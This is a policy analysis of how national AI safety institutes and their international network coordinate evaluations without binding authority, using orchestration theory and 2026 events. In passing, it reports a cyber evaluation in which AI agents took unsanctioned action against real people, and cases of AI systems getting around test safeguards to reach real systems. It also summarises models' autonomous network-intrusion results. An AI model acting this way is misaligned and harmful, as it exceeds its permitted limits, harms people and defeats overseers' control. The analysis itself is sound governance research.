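# Coordinating National AI Safety Institutes Without Binding Authority

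## The institutes and their network

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to a network of such bodies and equivalent offices. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in December 2025. It cannot give its members orders, so its results depend on institutes choosing to take part. Political scientists use the term "orchestration" for governing in this way, by enlisting others through support and persuasion.

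*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the first three institutes, the British, American and Japanese. All three are technical government bodies with no regulatory powers. They focus on the safety of advanced models and leave the rest of AI policy to other agencies. They do research, help to write standards and work with foreign counterparts, and testing models is central to all of this work.

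### One evaluation, from access to report

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, to find out how well it could carry out cyberattacks without human help.

No British law obliges companies to give the UK's AI Security Institute access to their models, so it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers. The institute later noted that it had tested Mythos Preview before deployment under these arrangements. Developers also control which version of a model evaluators see. Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, and refusals would hide what a model can do, so some cyber tests use a version with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has confirmed that outside evaluators, including the UK institute,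 have tested such versions of its models.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Such challenges test skills in isolation, but real attacks chain dozens of steps together, so the institute also built a simulated company network, or cyber range, called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, which the institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

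A model's score depends a good deal on elicitation, the evaluator's effort to bring out the model's full ability through the choice of prompts, tools and settings. One setting that mattered here was the limit on tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The institute gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at the range, with up to 100 million tokens for each. Results were still improving at that limit, and the institute expected further gains with more tokens, so the published score is a lower bound on the model's ability. An institute with a smaller token budget would probably have reported a lower score.

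Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, built around industrial control systems. Because it got stuck in the office-computing part, the institute drew no firm conclusion about its skill with industrial equipment.

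Finally, the institute published a report on the results and their limits. The ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. The report advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep proper logs, but it placed no obligation on Anthropic.

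Such results go out of date quickly. Anthropic soon supplied a newer version of the same model, which completed both ranges. By December 2026 the institute had built a harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), although a set-up error had given the model a head start. The tests also carry risk. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* includes a 2026 incident report on AI agents that took sustained and unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. To do this work, a government needs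 secure facilities and a steady supply of new tests as well as access to models.

### From Bletchley to Seoul

The British institute grew out of a Foundation Model Taskforce that the UK government announced in April 2023. That November the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States announced their institutes. Governments there signed the Bletchley Declaration, which singled out the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Japan set up its institute in February 2024. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit, in Seoul, governments released a Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, which the Network took as its starting point.

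The Network launched in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International…*, a fact sheet from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the members' contributions: a mission statement, a first joint testing exercise, a statement on risk assessment, and more than $11 million in pledges for research on AI-generated content. The money came from national agencies and foundations. Korea, for instance, promised $7.2 million over four years to its own research programme. The members had yet to discuss how the Network would govern itself and how often it would meet.

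In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) named four areas of work:

- research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, with members sharing the most relevant results;
- common best practices for testing, which may include joint exercises and shared results from domestic evaluations;
- shared approaches to questions such as how to interpret a test;
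- inclusion of countries at all levels of development, through shared information and technical tools.

These are carefully worded statements of intention. Each of the four begins with "We plan" and includes the qualifier "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and the whole list applies only "in line with our mandates". The statement sets no deadline or financial contribution and provides no procedure for dealing with a member that does nothing. It is made on behalf of the institutes and offices, which describe themselves as technical organisations and the Network as a forum. It creates no legal duties, and a member can withhold a test result without breaking a commitment.

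Members met again in San Diego in early December 2025 and dropped "safety" from the Network's name. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for the science of measurement to keep pace with the technology. Britain became the Network's coordinator at the same meeting. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'*.

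The British and American institutes have both dropped "safety" from their names. Britain changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. In May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a new title for the American institute that would have kept the word. In June, however, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the new name as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A NIST consortium on AI safety also dropped the word in 2026, a change NIST linked to President Trump's AI action plan (The National, 2026). CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super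 intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

The British announcement does not mention American wishes, so any political explanation for the Network's new name is an inference. The name is not the only change in vocabulary. The 2024 mission statement referred to risks and to minimising harm, while the 2025 announcement never uses the word "risk" and presents evaluation as a way to build trust and speed adoption. The work seems to have changed less, since CAISI's mandate still directs its evaluations at cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

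The Network met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members completed their first best practice document there, written mainly for evaluators outside government. Three institutes also published papers around the meeting. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the model alone, and France's wrote about what to prioritize when time and computing power are short. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, except where details could help someone build a weapon or mount a cyberattack. Members agreed to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

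### Ten members, one regulator

The membership has not changed since the launch. The table gives each member's body and its legal position. The funding figures come from Araujo and colleagues, except for Korea's, which is in the NIST fact sheet. They date from 2024 or earlier and mix start-up money with running costs, so they give only a rough idea of scale. A dash means that neither source gives the information.

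| Member | Body | Parent ministry or agency | Early funding | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | – | None |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | C$50 million | None |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | €46.5 million for set-up | Enforces the AI Act |
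| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) | Prime Minister's services and economy ministry | – | None |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Council for Science, Technology and Innovation | – | None |
| Kenya | Government office, unnamed in the mission statement | – | – | None |
| Republic of Korea | AI Safety Institute | Ministry of Science and ICT | $7.2 million over four years, for research on AI-generated content only | None |
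| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute (Digital Trust Centre) | Infocomm Media Development Authority | $37 million for set-up (2022) | None |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | £100 million until 2030 | None |
| United States | CAISSI (formerly CAISI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | $10 million for 2024/25 | None; voluntary agreements |

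Of the ten bodies, only the EU AI Office enforces a law, the EU's AI Act, under which it supervises companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe. It can demand documents from these companies and evaluate their models itself, and the Commission can fine those that do not comply. The other nine bodies have to ask companies for access, and their findings change a company's behaviour only if the company, or another agency with legal powers, acts on them.

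A developer may well show more to an institute that cannot fine it. Araujo and colleagues describe the early institutes' relations with industry as close and productive, but they also report critics' worry that the institutes could lose their impartiality as a result.

The difference in powers also complicates work inside the Network. A test method that ten members agree on is technical advice in Tokyo or Ottawa, but in Brussels, where the Network's member enforces the law, it could become part of a case against a company. The American member has orders to resist that kind of law. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

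### Independent evaluators and standards bodies

Independent evaluators, which are non-governmental organisations that test AI models they did not develop, work alongside the government institutes. One is Apollo Research, among the firms that have grown up around the British institute. Like most institutes, these evaluators depend on whatever access a developer grants, but they have no government to support them if the developer refuses. Access widened in 2026, when leading companies committed to letting outside evaluators see their operations. Access alone does not produce useful findings, a caution reflected in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, a free testing framework from the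 UK institute.

Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write technical specifications for an industry to share, usually through committees in which companies, governments and researchers negotiate the text. A standard becomes binding only when a law or contract refers to it. A committee's definition of an adequate test can then decide whether a product may be sold. Institutes supply these committees with material. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explains that the institute does not seek to mandate requirements but hopes the practices it develops with industry will later inform formal standards. Araujo and colleagues note a complaint that institutes risk duplicating what standards bodies already do. Countries also compete over standards, and CAISI's mandate includes work to ensure American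 dominance of international ones.

### What members cannot compel

An arrangement built on goodwill showed its weakness in September 2026. The White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from the British institute until US agencies finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report cited by Cavanaugh and Camilleri. According to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026), this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute. Access returned after 17 days. During that time Britain, the Network's coordinator, had no legal means of obtaining the models, and the mission statement gave it no claim against the United States, the Network's first chair. Only two months earlier, the two countries' institutes had jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment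 of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

New legislation could give the British institute a right to test models, at least those that companies want to sell in Britain, but it would not oblige the American body to share results or the Japanese one to adopt a method. Similarly, the EU AI Office can require a company to hand over documents but cannot require anything of the network's other nine members.

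## How orchestration works and when it can succeed

Governments often give international organisations ambitious goals and few means of reaching them. *Orchestration* (2015), a chapter by the political scientists Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl, lists the usual limits: restrictive treaties, close supervision by member states, and little money or staff. They argue that such an organisation can still have influence if it finds and supports others who share its goals.

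### Finding, supporting and steering an intermediary

In orchestration, an orchestrator enlists an intermediary, which tries to change the behaviour of a target. For AI, the possible intermediaries are safety institutes, independent evaluators and standards bodies. The main targets are the companies that develop AI models.

*Two Logics of Indirect Governance* (Abbott, Genschel and colleagues, 2015) describes how the relationship between an orchestrator and an intermediary develops. Because the orchestrator cannot order anyone to help, it first looks for an intermediary that already shares its goal. It then offers support. Material support, such as money or staff, increases what the intermediary can do. Ideational support, such as guidance, formal approval or political endorsement, makes targets take the intermediary more seriously. Support also gives the orchestrator some leverage, since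 it can attach conditions and influence how the intermediary defines the problem. If the intermediary loses interest, the orchestrator can withdraw its support but cannot force the intermediary to cooperate.

*Orchestrating Global Solution Networks* (Abbott and Hale, 2014) describes how the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) took this route with company reporting. For several years UNEP urged companies directly to publish sustainability reports, with limited progress. It then joined two American non-profits in setting up the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI), which wrote a common reporting standard. UNEP provided administrative help in the early years and publicly endorsed the new body. By 2014 more than 1,800 companies were using the standard.

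A coordinator of AI evaluations could work in much the same way. It might look for institutes that already test models for hacking skills, offer them computing time and a set of proven tasks, and ask them in return to publish the token limit and number of attempts used for every score. If an institute refused, the coordinator could only make a better offer.

### Orchestration and delegation

Abbott and his co-authors classify ways of governing by whether the governor deals with the target directly or through someone else, and by whether it can command the party it deals with (hard governance) or only persuade and support it (soft governance). The table gives an AI example for each combination.

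| | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Hierarchy: the EU AI Office demands documents from a developer | Collaboration: the UK's AI Security Institute tests a model that a developer has agreed to share |
| Indirect | Delegation: a government authorises a laboratory to certify AI systems and can withdraw the authorisation | Orchestration: the Network encourages evaluators to follow its guidance when they test developers' models |

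Delegation and orchestration both work through a third party, but they tend to fail in different ways. In delegation, the governor grants authority on conditions and can revoke it. It can therefore choose the most capable agent, even one with different goals, and use contracts and monitoring to control it. The risk is that the agent does less than it promised. For example, many towns contracted out their water supply from the 1980s, and Abbott and colleagues note that many later took it back because the companies had neglected maintenance. An orchestrator cannot revoke authority, so it has to choose intermediaries that share its goals and accept whatever abilities they have. Its main risk is that a willing intermediary will be unable to do the job.

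In practice there is no sharp line between the two. Governments rarely cancel contracts with arms manufacturers, even when weapons arrive late and over budget, because replacing the supplier would be costly and embarrassing. Few organisations can test the strongest AI models, so a government that hired one of these organisations might likewise have to rely on persuasion, whatever the terms of the contract. Standards bodies can also move gradually from one category towards the other. *To Antipolis, my sisters!* describes how the European Commission once used bodies such as ETSI, which writes telecommunications standards, only to implement its rules. ETSI now also helps to shape, monitor and enforce standards.

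Some tasks need an independent third party. States accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency only if they do not see the inspectors as agents of a rival, and a foreign government will probably judge an AI evaluation similarly. However, orchestration works badly when the intermediary has to risk heavy losses for the orchestrator. The city-states of Renaissance Italy could not make the mercenary captains they relied on fight battles that threatened the captains' livelihoods. An independent evaluator that depends on a developer for access faces a milder version of this problem, because it could lose that access if it publishes a damaging result.

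### Six techniques

Orchestrators have a fairly standard set of techniques, and the Network or its members already use most of them.

- Convening brings possible partners together. The Network does this through its meetings.
- Agenda-setting directs their attention to a shared problem. At their 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members chose AI agents as their next subject.
- Assistance adds to what intermediaries can do. The UK institute's free framework, Inspect, saves other evaluators from building their own.
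- Endorsement lends them authority. An evaluator that follows the Network's best practice document can cite the backing of ten public bodies.
- Coordination divides up work and reduces overlap, as in a joint testing exercise that several institutes design or run together.
- Reputational incentives reward or embarrass. A coordinator could publish a list of the developers that gave evaluators access before releasing a model. The Network's mission statement provides for nothing of this kind.

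Only the last of these puts much pressure on an unwilling party. The others make cooperation easier or more attractive for institutes that already want to cooperate.

### When organisations orchestrate

*International Organizations as Orchestrators*, edited by the same four political scientists, uses case studies to test six hypotheses about when international organisations choose to orchestrate. The cases broadly confirm the hypotheses, which do not predict whether orchestration will succeed.

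The first is that organisations orchestrate when they lack the capabilities to govern in other ways. *The High Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* describes a clear case, in which states gave a UN forum an enormous mandate but limited authority and few resources. The Network also fits, since it has no legal powers or guaranteed funding.

Suitable intermediaries must also be available. The Network has many willing partners in its ten members, independent evaluators and standards bodies, but their abilities vary widely, as the members' early budgets suggest.

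Another hypothesis concerns focality, which means holding the central place in a field, so that others turn to an organisation first. The World Health Organization (WHO) is focal in tracking disease outbreaks, where it orchestrates with some success, but not in development aid for health, where its attempts have increasingly been frustrated. The Network's position is uncertain. It includes the United States and the European Union but not China, which proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) places that body in an already crowded set of overlapping AI institutions.

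Orchestration is also more likely where an organisation has an entrepreneurial culture. This is harder to judge for the Network, which depends on its members for initiative. Two of them come from the American and British governments, which have plenty of practice at orchestration. Abbott and Hale examined 223 international networks and found that 53 were at least partly products of orchestration. Only six organisations, including these two governments, were involved in 42 of the 53.

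The fifth condition is goal divergence among member states. When members disagree, they are less likely to adopt binding rules, and softer methods become more attractive. The Network fits this hypothesis well because its European and American members differ widely on regulation. But disagreement can also keep orchestration weak. In European telecommunications, persistent differences led governments to resist closer ties between the European Commission and the network of national regulators it worked through.

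The last hypothesis is that organisations orchestrate more when states supervise them loosely. The Network does not fit this hypothesis, because its members are government bodies that answer to ministries.

Abbott and Hale think an orchestrator is unlikely to succeed if those it wants to influence do not see it as legitimate, or if it has nothing to offer them. They add that powerful targets can defeat orchestration by refusing to cooperate. AI is a difficult case because the targets include some of the world's most valuable companies, whose governments may side with them.

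### Willing but unable

Abbott and colleagues illustrate the problem of incapable intermediaries with reconciliation work in postwar Kosovo. Foreign donors looked for local groups that shared their aim and found multi-ethnic organisations run by women, young intellectuals and others free of ethnic hatred. The same qualities made these groups politically weak, because each side distrusted people who refused to take sides. The donors could have made them more influential by encouraging them to pick a side, but that would have defeated the purpose of reconciliation.

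Support can also make its recipients less dependent on whoever provides it. In the 1990s, European governments helped their banks grow into national champions that could resist foreign takeovers. As the banks expanded abroad, they depended less on their home governments, and many later lobbied for European instead of national supervision. Similarly, an AI institute that used the Network's help to build its own facilities and relationships with developers would need the Network less.

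When the intermediary is willing but incapable, orchestration can decay into feigned governance, with activity but no effect. Abbott and colleagues call this "whitewashing", or "bluewashing" when the UN is the orchestrator. In AI evaluation, it can happen without any dishonesty if an institute with a small token budget publishes a misleadingly low score that reassures people. Approval from the Network would make this worse, because more people would believe the score. Abbott and Snidal (2010) point out in *International regulation without international government* that endorsement cannot make up for a lack of capacity. Even GRI, the successful reporting scheme, does not check or enforce companies' use of its standard.

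The other form of decay is symbolic cooperation, in which an intermediary that has lost interest stays but limits itself to gestures. The arrangement then becomes what the four authors call "multi-actor handholding". In the Network, an institute could attend every meeting and approve every document without changing how it tests. Unlike open departure, symbolic membership is hard to detect unless members report which tests they ran, on which models and by which methods.

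### Better than nothing?

Abbott and colleagues accept these weaknesses but argue that critics often compare orchestration with the wrong thing. When delegation isn't a realistic option, they say, the alternative is no governance at all, so even fairly ineffective orchestration may be the best option available. Mengesha (2026) similarly argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that where no strong institution exists for AI, people should judge a coordination mechanism by whether it measurably improves on the status quo, not by whether it guarantees results.

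The argument for orchestration is strong when more powerful tools are unavailable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a conditional AI safety treaty, but treaties need wide political agreement, and American presidents have often struggled to get them through the Senate. No group of governments seems close to giving a common body power over their AI institutes.

Much of what the Network does should nevertheless be compared with what governments do or could do without it, rather than with no governance at all. The EU already has a binding AI law, and Britain could pass one. Governments also cooperate outside the Network, as in the joint British and American test of Kimi K3. The Network's contribution is what it adds to such laws and bilateral work, which is a good deal less than everything its members achieve. That contribution is hard to measure. Zaring (2009), in *What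 Makes Networks Effective*, compares five networks to which the US securities regulator belonged and warns that scholars do not even agree on what counts as success, partly because each agency and issue starts from a different point.

The comparison also overlooks the harm that weak governance may do by reducing demand for stronger governance. *International Organizations as Orchestrators* found in its case studies that states often welcome orchestration because it does not require them to create strong institutions. A government under pressure to regulate AI could point to its membership of the Network instead. Nobody has shown that this has happened, and the institutes' work could equally help governments legislate by showing what regulators can test. Still, the "better than nothing" argument is most convincing for tasks such as agreeing on a common file format, where no law is pending,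 and least convincing where an institute's reassurance might replace a legal duty.

### Coordination and enforcement

How well a voluntary network can do depends heavily on the kind of problem it faces. Suppose two countries test AI models and each has its own format for recording results. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the benefit to Country A and the second is the benefit to Country B. The numbers are invented, and at first only their ranking matters.

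| Choosing a test format | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| A uses format Y | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

Two countries do better with the same format because they can then compare results and reuse each other's work. Once they have settled on one, neither gains by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. To solve this kind of coordination problem, they need a meeting, a proposal and some confidence that the other side will follow.

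The institutes may still argue about which format to choose, since A prefers X and B prefers Y. Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, considers what a coordinating institution for AI could do and warns that the participants with the most resources are likely to dominate the common position. Smaller members have reason to worry about this, given the reach of Britain's testing framework and American ambitions in standard-setting. But they may still prefer someone else's format to having no common format.

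The second table describes a choice about how thoroughly to test new models. Thorough testing makes everyone safer, but it costs money and delays their release, so a country that tests lightly gives its own companies an advantage.

| Choosing how much to test | B tests thoroughly | B tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| A tests thoroughly | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A tests lightly | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests thoroughly, A gets 4 by testing lightly and 3 by testing thoroughly. If B tests lightly, A gets 2 by testing lightly and 1 by testing thoroughly. Each country therefore does better by testing lightly, whatever the other does, so both get 2 when they could have had 3 by testing thoroughly. This is an enforcement problem, known in game theory as a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to test thoroughly does not solve it, because each country gains by breaking the promise. Mengesha sees the same pattern in preparations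 for AI failures, where the benefits spread widely but the burden falls on those who slow down or pay for standby capacity.

Repeating the choice every year can help. Suppose that each country tests thoroughly until it catches the other testing lightly, then tests lightly for good. A country that cheats gains one point in the first year (4 instead of 3) and loses one point in every later year (2 instead of 3). If the relationship has at least a one-half chance of continuing each year, the country can expect at least one later year on average, so cheating brings no net gain. The threat works only if each country can see how thoroughly the other tests. A published score does not show this, because a low score may reflect a weak model or a weak test. Publishing the methods behind scores therefore helps with enforcement as well as comparison. This gives some support to Mengesha's suggestion that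 transparency might greatly improve coordination even without legal commitments, although he also cites experiments in which cooperation collapsed when players did not know the threshold for catastrophe.

The second table may also exaggerate the conflict. Light testing is worth one extra point in either column, so a country would test thoroughly regardless of what others did if the added protection for its own banks and hospitals were worth more than one point. Britain's extensive tests of hacking ability look like an example. Governments are probably most tempted to test lightly when the main danger falls on other countries, or when a bad result would hurt a company they want to promote.

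### Verdier's critique

Legal scholars had already argued about these limits in the 2000s, when they debated networks of national regulators. Slaughter (2004), in *An Effective World Order*, described government bodies dealing directly with their foreign counterparts through increasingly dense networks. She opens the chapter with an American antitrust official praising workshops where frontline enforcers can "meet one another and try to solve common practical problems".

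Verdier (2009), in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits*, was more cautious, arguing that such networks can overcome some obstacles to cooperation but are poorly equipped to settle conflicts over who bears the costs or to stop members from breaking their commitments. National regulators answer to their own governments and voters, and an informal network cannot override them. Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), written by a defender of networks, summarizes Verdier's charge as the claim that they are "ignorable". It replies with a list of their achievements, including accounting standards, mutual recognition in drug regulation and rules on how much capital banks must hold.

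The first two items on that list mostly solve coordination problems, since companies and regulators save effort when countries use compatible rules. Bank capital rules are a better counterexample, because a country can give its banks an advantage by letting them hold less capital. But these rules bind banks only where national authorities have put them into law, so the network still depended on its members' domestic powers.

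For AI, Verdier's argument suggests that the Network should do best at writing common methods and comparing results, and worst at getting a government to test its own leading companies as hard as those of rival countries. A best practice document can involve both easy and hard kinds of cooperation. For example, members can easily agree that evaluators should report their token budgets, but it is harder to ensure that evaluators spend enough on tokens.

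### Intermediaries that belong to governments

Orchestration theory is an awkward fit for AI safety institutes. In many of its examples, an international organisation works through charities, businesses or other private bodies to put pressure on governments or bypass them. AI safety institutes, however, belong to governments. Their scientists may share the Network's goals, but their ministers decide how far the scientists can act on those goals, as the White House's request to withhold new models from Britain showed.

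International bodies sometimes orchestrate officials successfully. *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* mentions that WHO sponsored a network of blood regulators to harmonise rules over which it had no direct authority, and that the G20, a group of large economies, sponsored the Financial Stability Board. The G20 example shows that governments can also be orchestrators. Hagebölling (2021), in *Concert Governance*, finds that the G7 and G20 have to strike a balance, because too much control over other institutions can undermine the competence that makes them useful. A ministry that edited its AI safety institute's test results would run the same risk.

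Because a safety institute belongs to a government, it answers to a minister, at least in a democracy. This addresses a common objection to private intermediaries, that they can exercise influence without answering to any electorate. But government ownership also makes some findings harder to obtain. Abbott and colleagues note that early modern states relied on unpaid local notables to collect taxes, and that these notables were poor at taxing themselves. An institute has a similar conflict of interest if its government wants the country's AI companies to win, and an outside orchestrator can do little about it unless that government agrees.

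## Who could coordinate, and what governments allow

Whoever coordinates the AI safety institutes needs the consent of the governments that own them. The coordinator has a modest job, which is to call meetings, circulate drafts, record which version of a test each institute ran, and find computers for joint exercises. Britain has held this role in the Network since December 2025, but other bodies could take over all or part of it.

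### Six candidates

The table compares six possible orchestrators. The OECD, a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, compares national policies and advises on them. The G7 is an informal group of seven large democracies. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The rows for a permanent secretariat and a new organisation are estimates, since neither exists yet.

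| Candidate | Mandate | Technical staff | Money | Membership | Standing with the institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network coordinator (UK in 2026) | Convenes members but cannot instruct them | Strong; tests models before release | National budget | The Network's ten members | High, but depends on access to American models |
| Permanent secretariat | Whatever the members agree | Small; could borrow staff from institutes | Would need regular contributions | The same ten, or more | Neutral but unproven |
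| OECD | Broad work on AI policy | Policy analysts, not model testers | Established budget | Includes seven Network countries, but not Kenya, Singapore or China | Good on policy, limited on testing |
| G7 | Political; the host sets the agenda each year | None of its own | Paid by the host | Five Network countries, Germany and Italy; the EU takes part | Access to leaders, little technical weight |
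| UN bodies on AI | Review evidence and bring governments together | 40 panel experts, no test facilities | Limited | Open to all 193 UN members | Broad legitimacy, few working ties |
| New organisation | Whatever its founders agree | None at first | None at first | Depends on its founders | None at first |

The main advantage of Britain's AI Security Institute is that its staff do the same work as the people they coordinate. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites Bloomberg's description of the institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks it has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The institute also has money to offer partners, and reports more than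 £15 million in grant funding for research. The OECD's catalogue of national AI policies lists international coordination among the institute's functions, in the entry *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026).

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute could be an honest broker because it does not belong to either AI superpower. But Britain has not always looked neutral. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes how the country moved towards American priorities in 2025, when both governments refused to sign a summit statement in Paris. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also warn against overstretching the institute's technical staff. Coordination would add to their work, since engineers would have less time to test models while they reconciled comments on drafts.

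A permanent secretariat could take over the administrative work of coordination. It would keep the files and contacts when the coordinator's role passed to another country, and one government's change of mind would affect it less. It would cost little compared with what Britain alone spends on testing, but the mission statement doesn't commit any member to pay for anything. A secretariat without testers would have trouble judging whether a proposed test was good. Institutes could lend it staff for a year or two at a time, though the small ones have few people to spare.

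The OECD could house such a secretariat. It has long compared national policies, and it runs a framework through which AI companies report on how they manage risk. Kenya and Singapore could take part even though they are not OECD members. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, has its secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and its members include Singapore and China.

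The G7 is better suited to giving political support than to running a technical programme, because it has no permanent staff and its priorities change with the host. The larger G20, which includes China, may soon matter more. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

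Only the UN bodies could claim to represent nearly every country. They would be a good way to spread methods and published results, especially to governments without an institute. But governments that hesitate to share details of an unreleased model with one ally are unlikely to share them with 193 countries.

The most workable arrangement is probably a small secretariat at the OECD, with an experienced institute leading the technical work. The coordinator's staff and standing matter more than its mandate, because none of the existing candidates could give an institute orders. Any of them would still depend on government support, and two declarations from the autumn of 2026 give some idea of what governments were willing to support.

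### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On 21 September 2026 a group of national leaders called for stronger control of frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. They were responding partly to recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), contains three requests:

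- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and ensure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new international institution. It would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

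The word "mandatory" appears only in the request to companies. No government promised to make testing compulsory by law, and a company can drop a rule it has imposed on itself. The request about a new institution is also cautious, since states need only "explore" the idea.

Even so, such an institution would need the institutes' work. Before it could convene states over a dangerous capability, someone would have to establish that a model had crossed the threshold. Suppose the threshold were the ability to take over a company network without human help. One institute might find that a model could do this, while another, testing with a smaller token budget, might find that it could not. The governments would then be arguing about test methods during an emergency.

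The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Norway, Germany, Canada, South Africa, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. Stanciuc counted 21 countries on a list that the Dutch government published a day later. France is not on the official list, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentioned its absence in the headline. The United States, China, Britain, Japan and India had not signed either. The Call remains open to other leaders.

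### The Paris Declaration

Seven weeks later, on 9 November, President Macron brought together heads of government, company leaders and researchers for talks on AI safety. About 50 people took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* (2026). The French presidency published the resulting document as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), and the Dutch government published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026).

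The signatories made three commitments, and the one on evaluation matters most for the Network. They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The framework would focus particularly on cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over AI systems. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold test protocols and results.

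In this part of the Declaration, the signatories "recognize the role" that existing networks, including NAAIMES, can play in making methods and results more comparable and more accessible across regions. In orchestration terms, this is an endorsement, but it comes with no money, deadline or new task. The signatories also did not say who would run the repository. A coordinator could reasonably volunteer, since the job is clear and needs no authority over anyone.

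The signatories promised, in the commitment on accountability, to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. This adds little in a country whose authorities have set no such standards. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. They agreed to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives evaluators little access now could keep that promise without changing anything.

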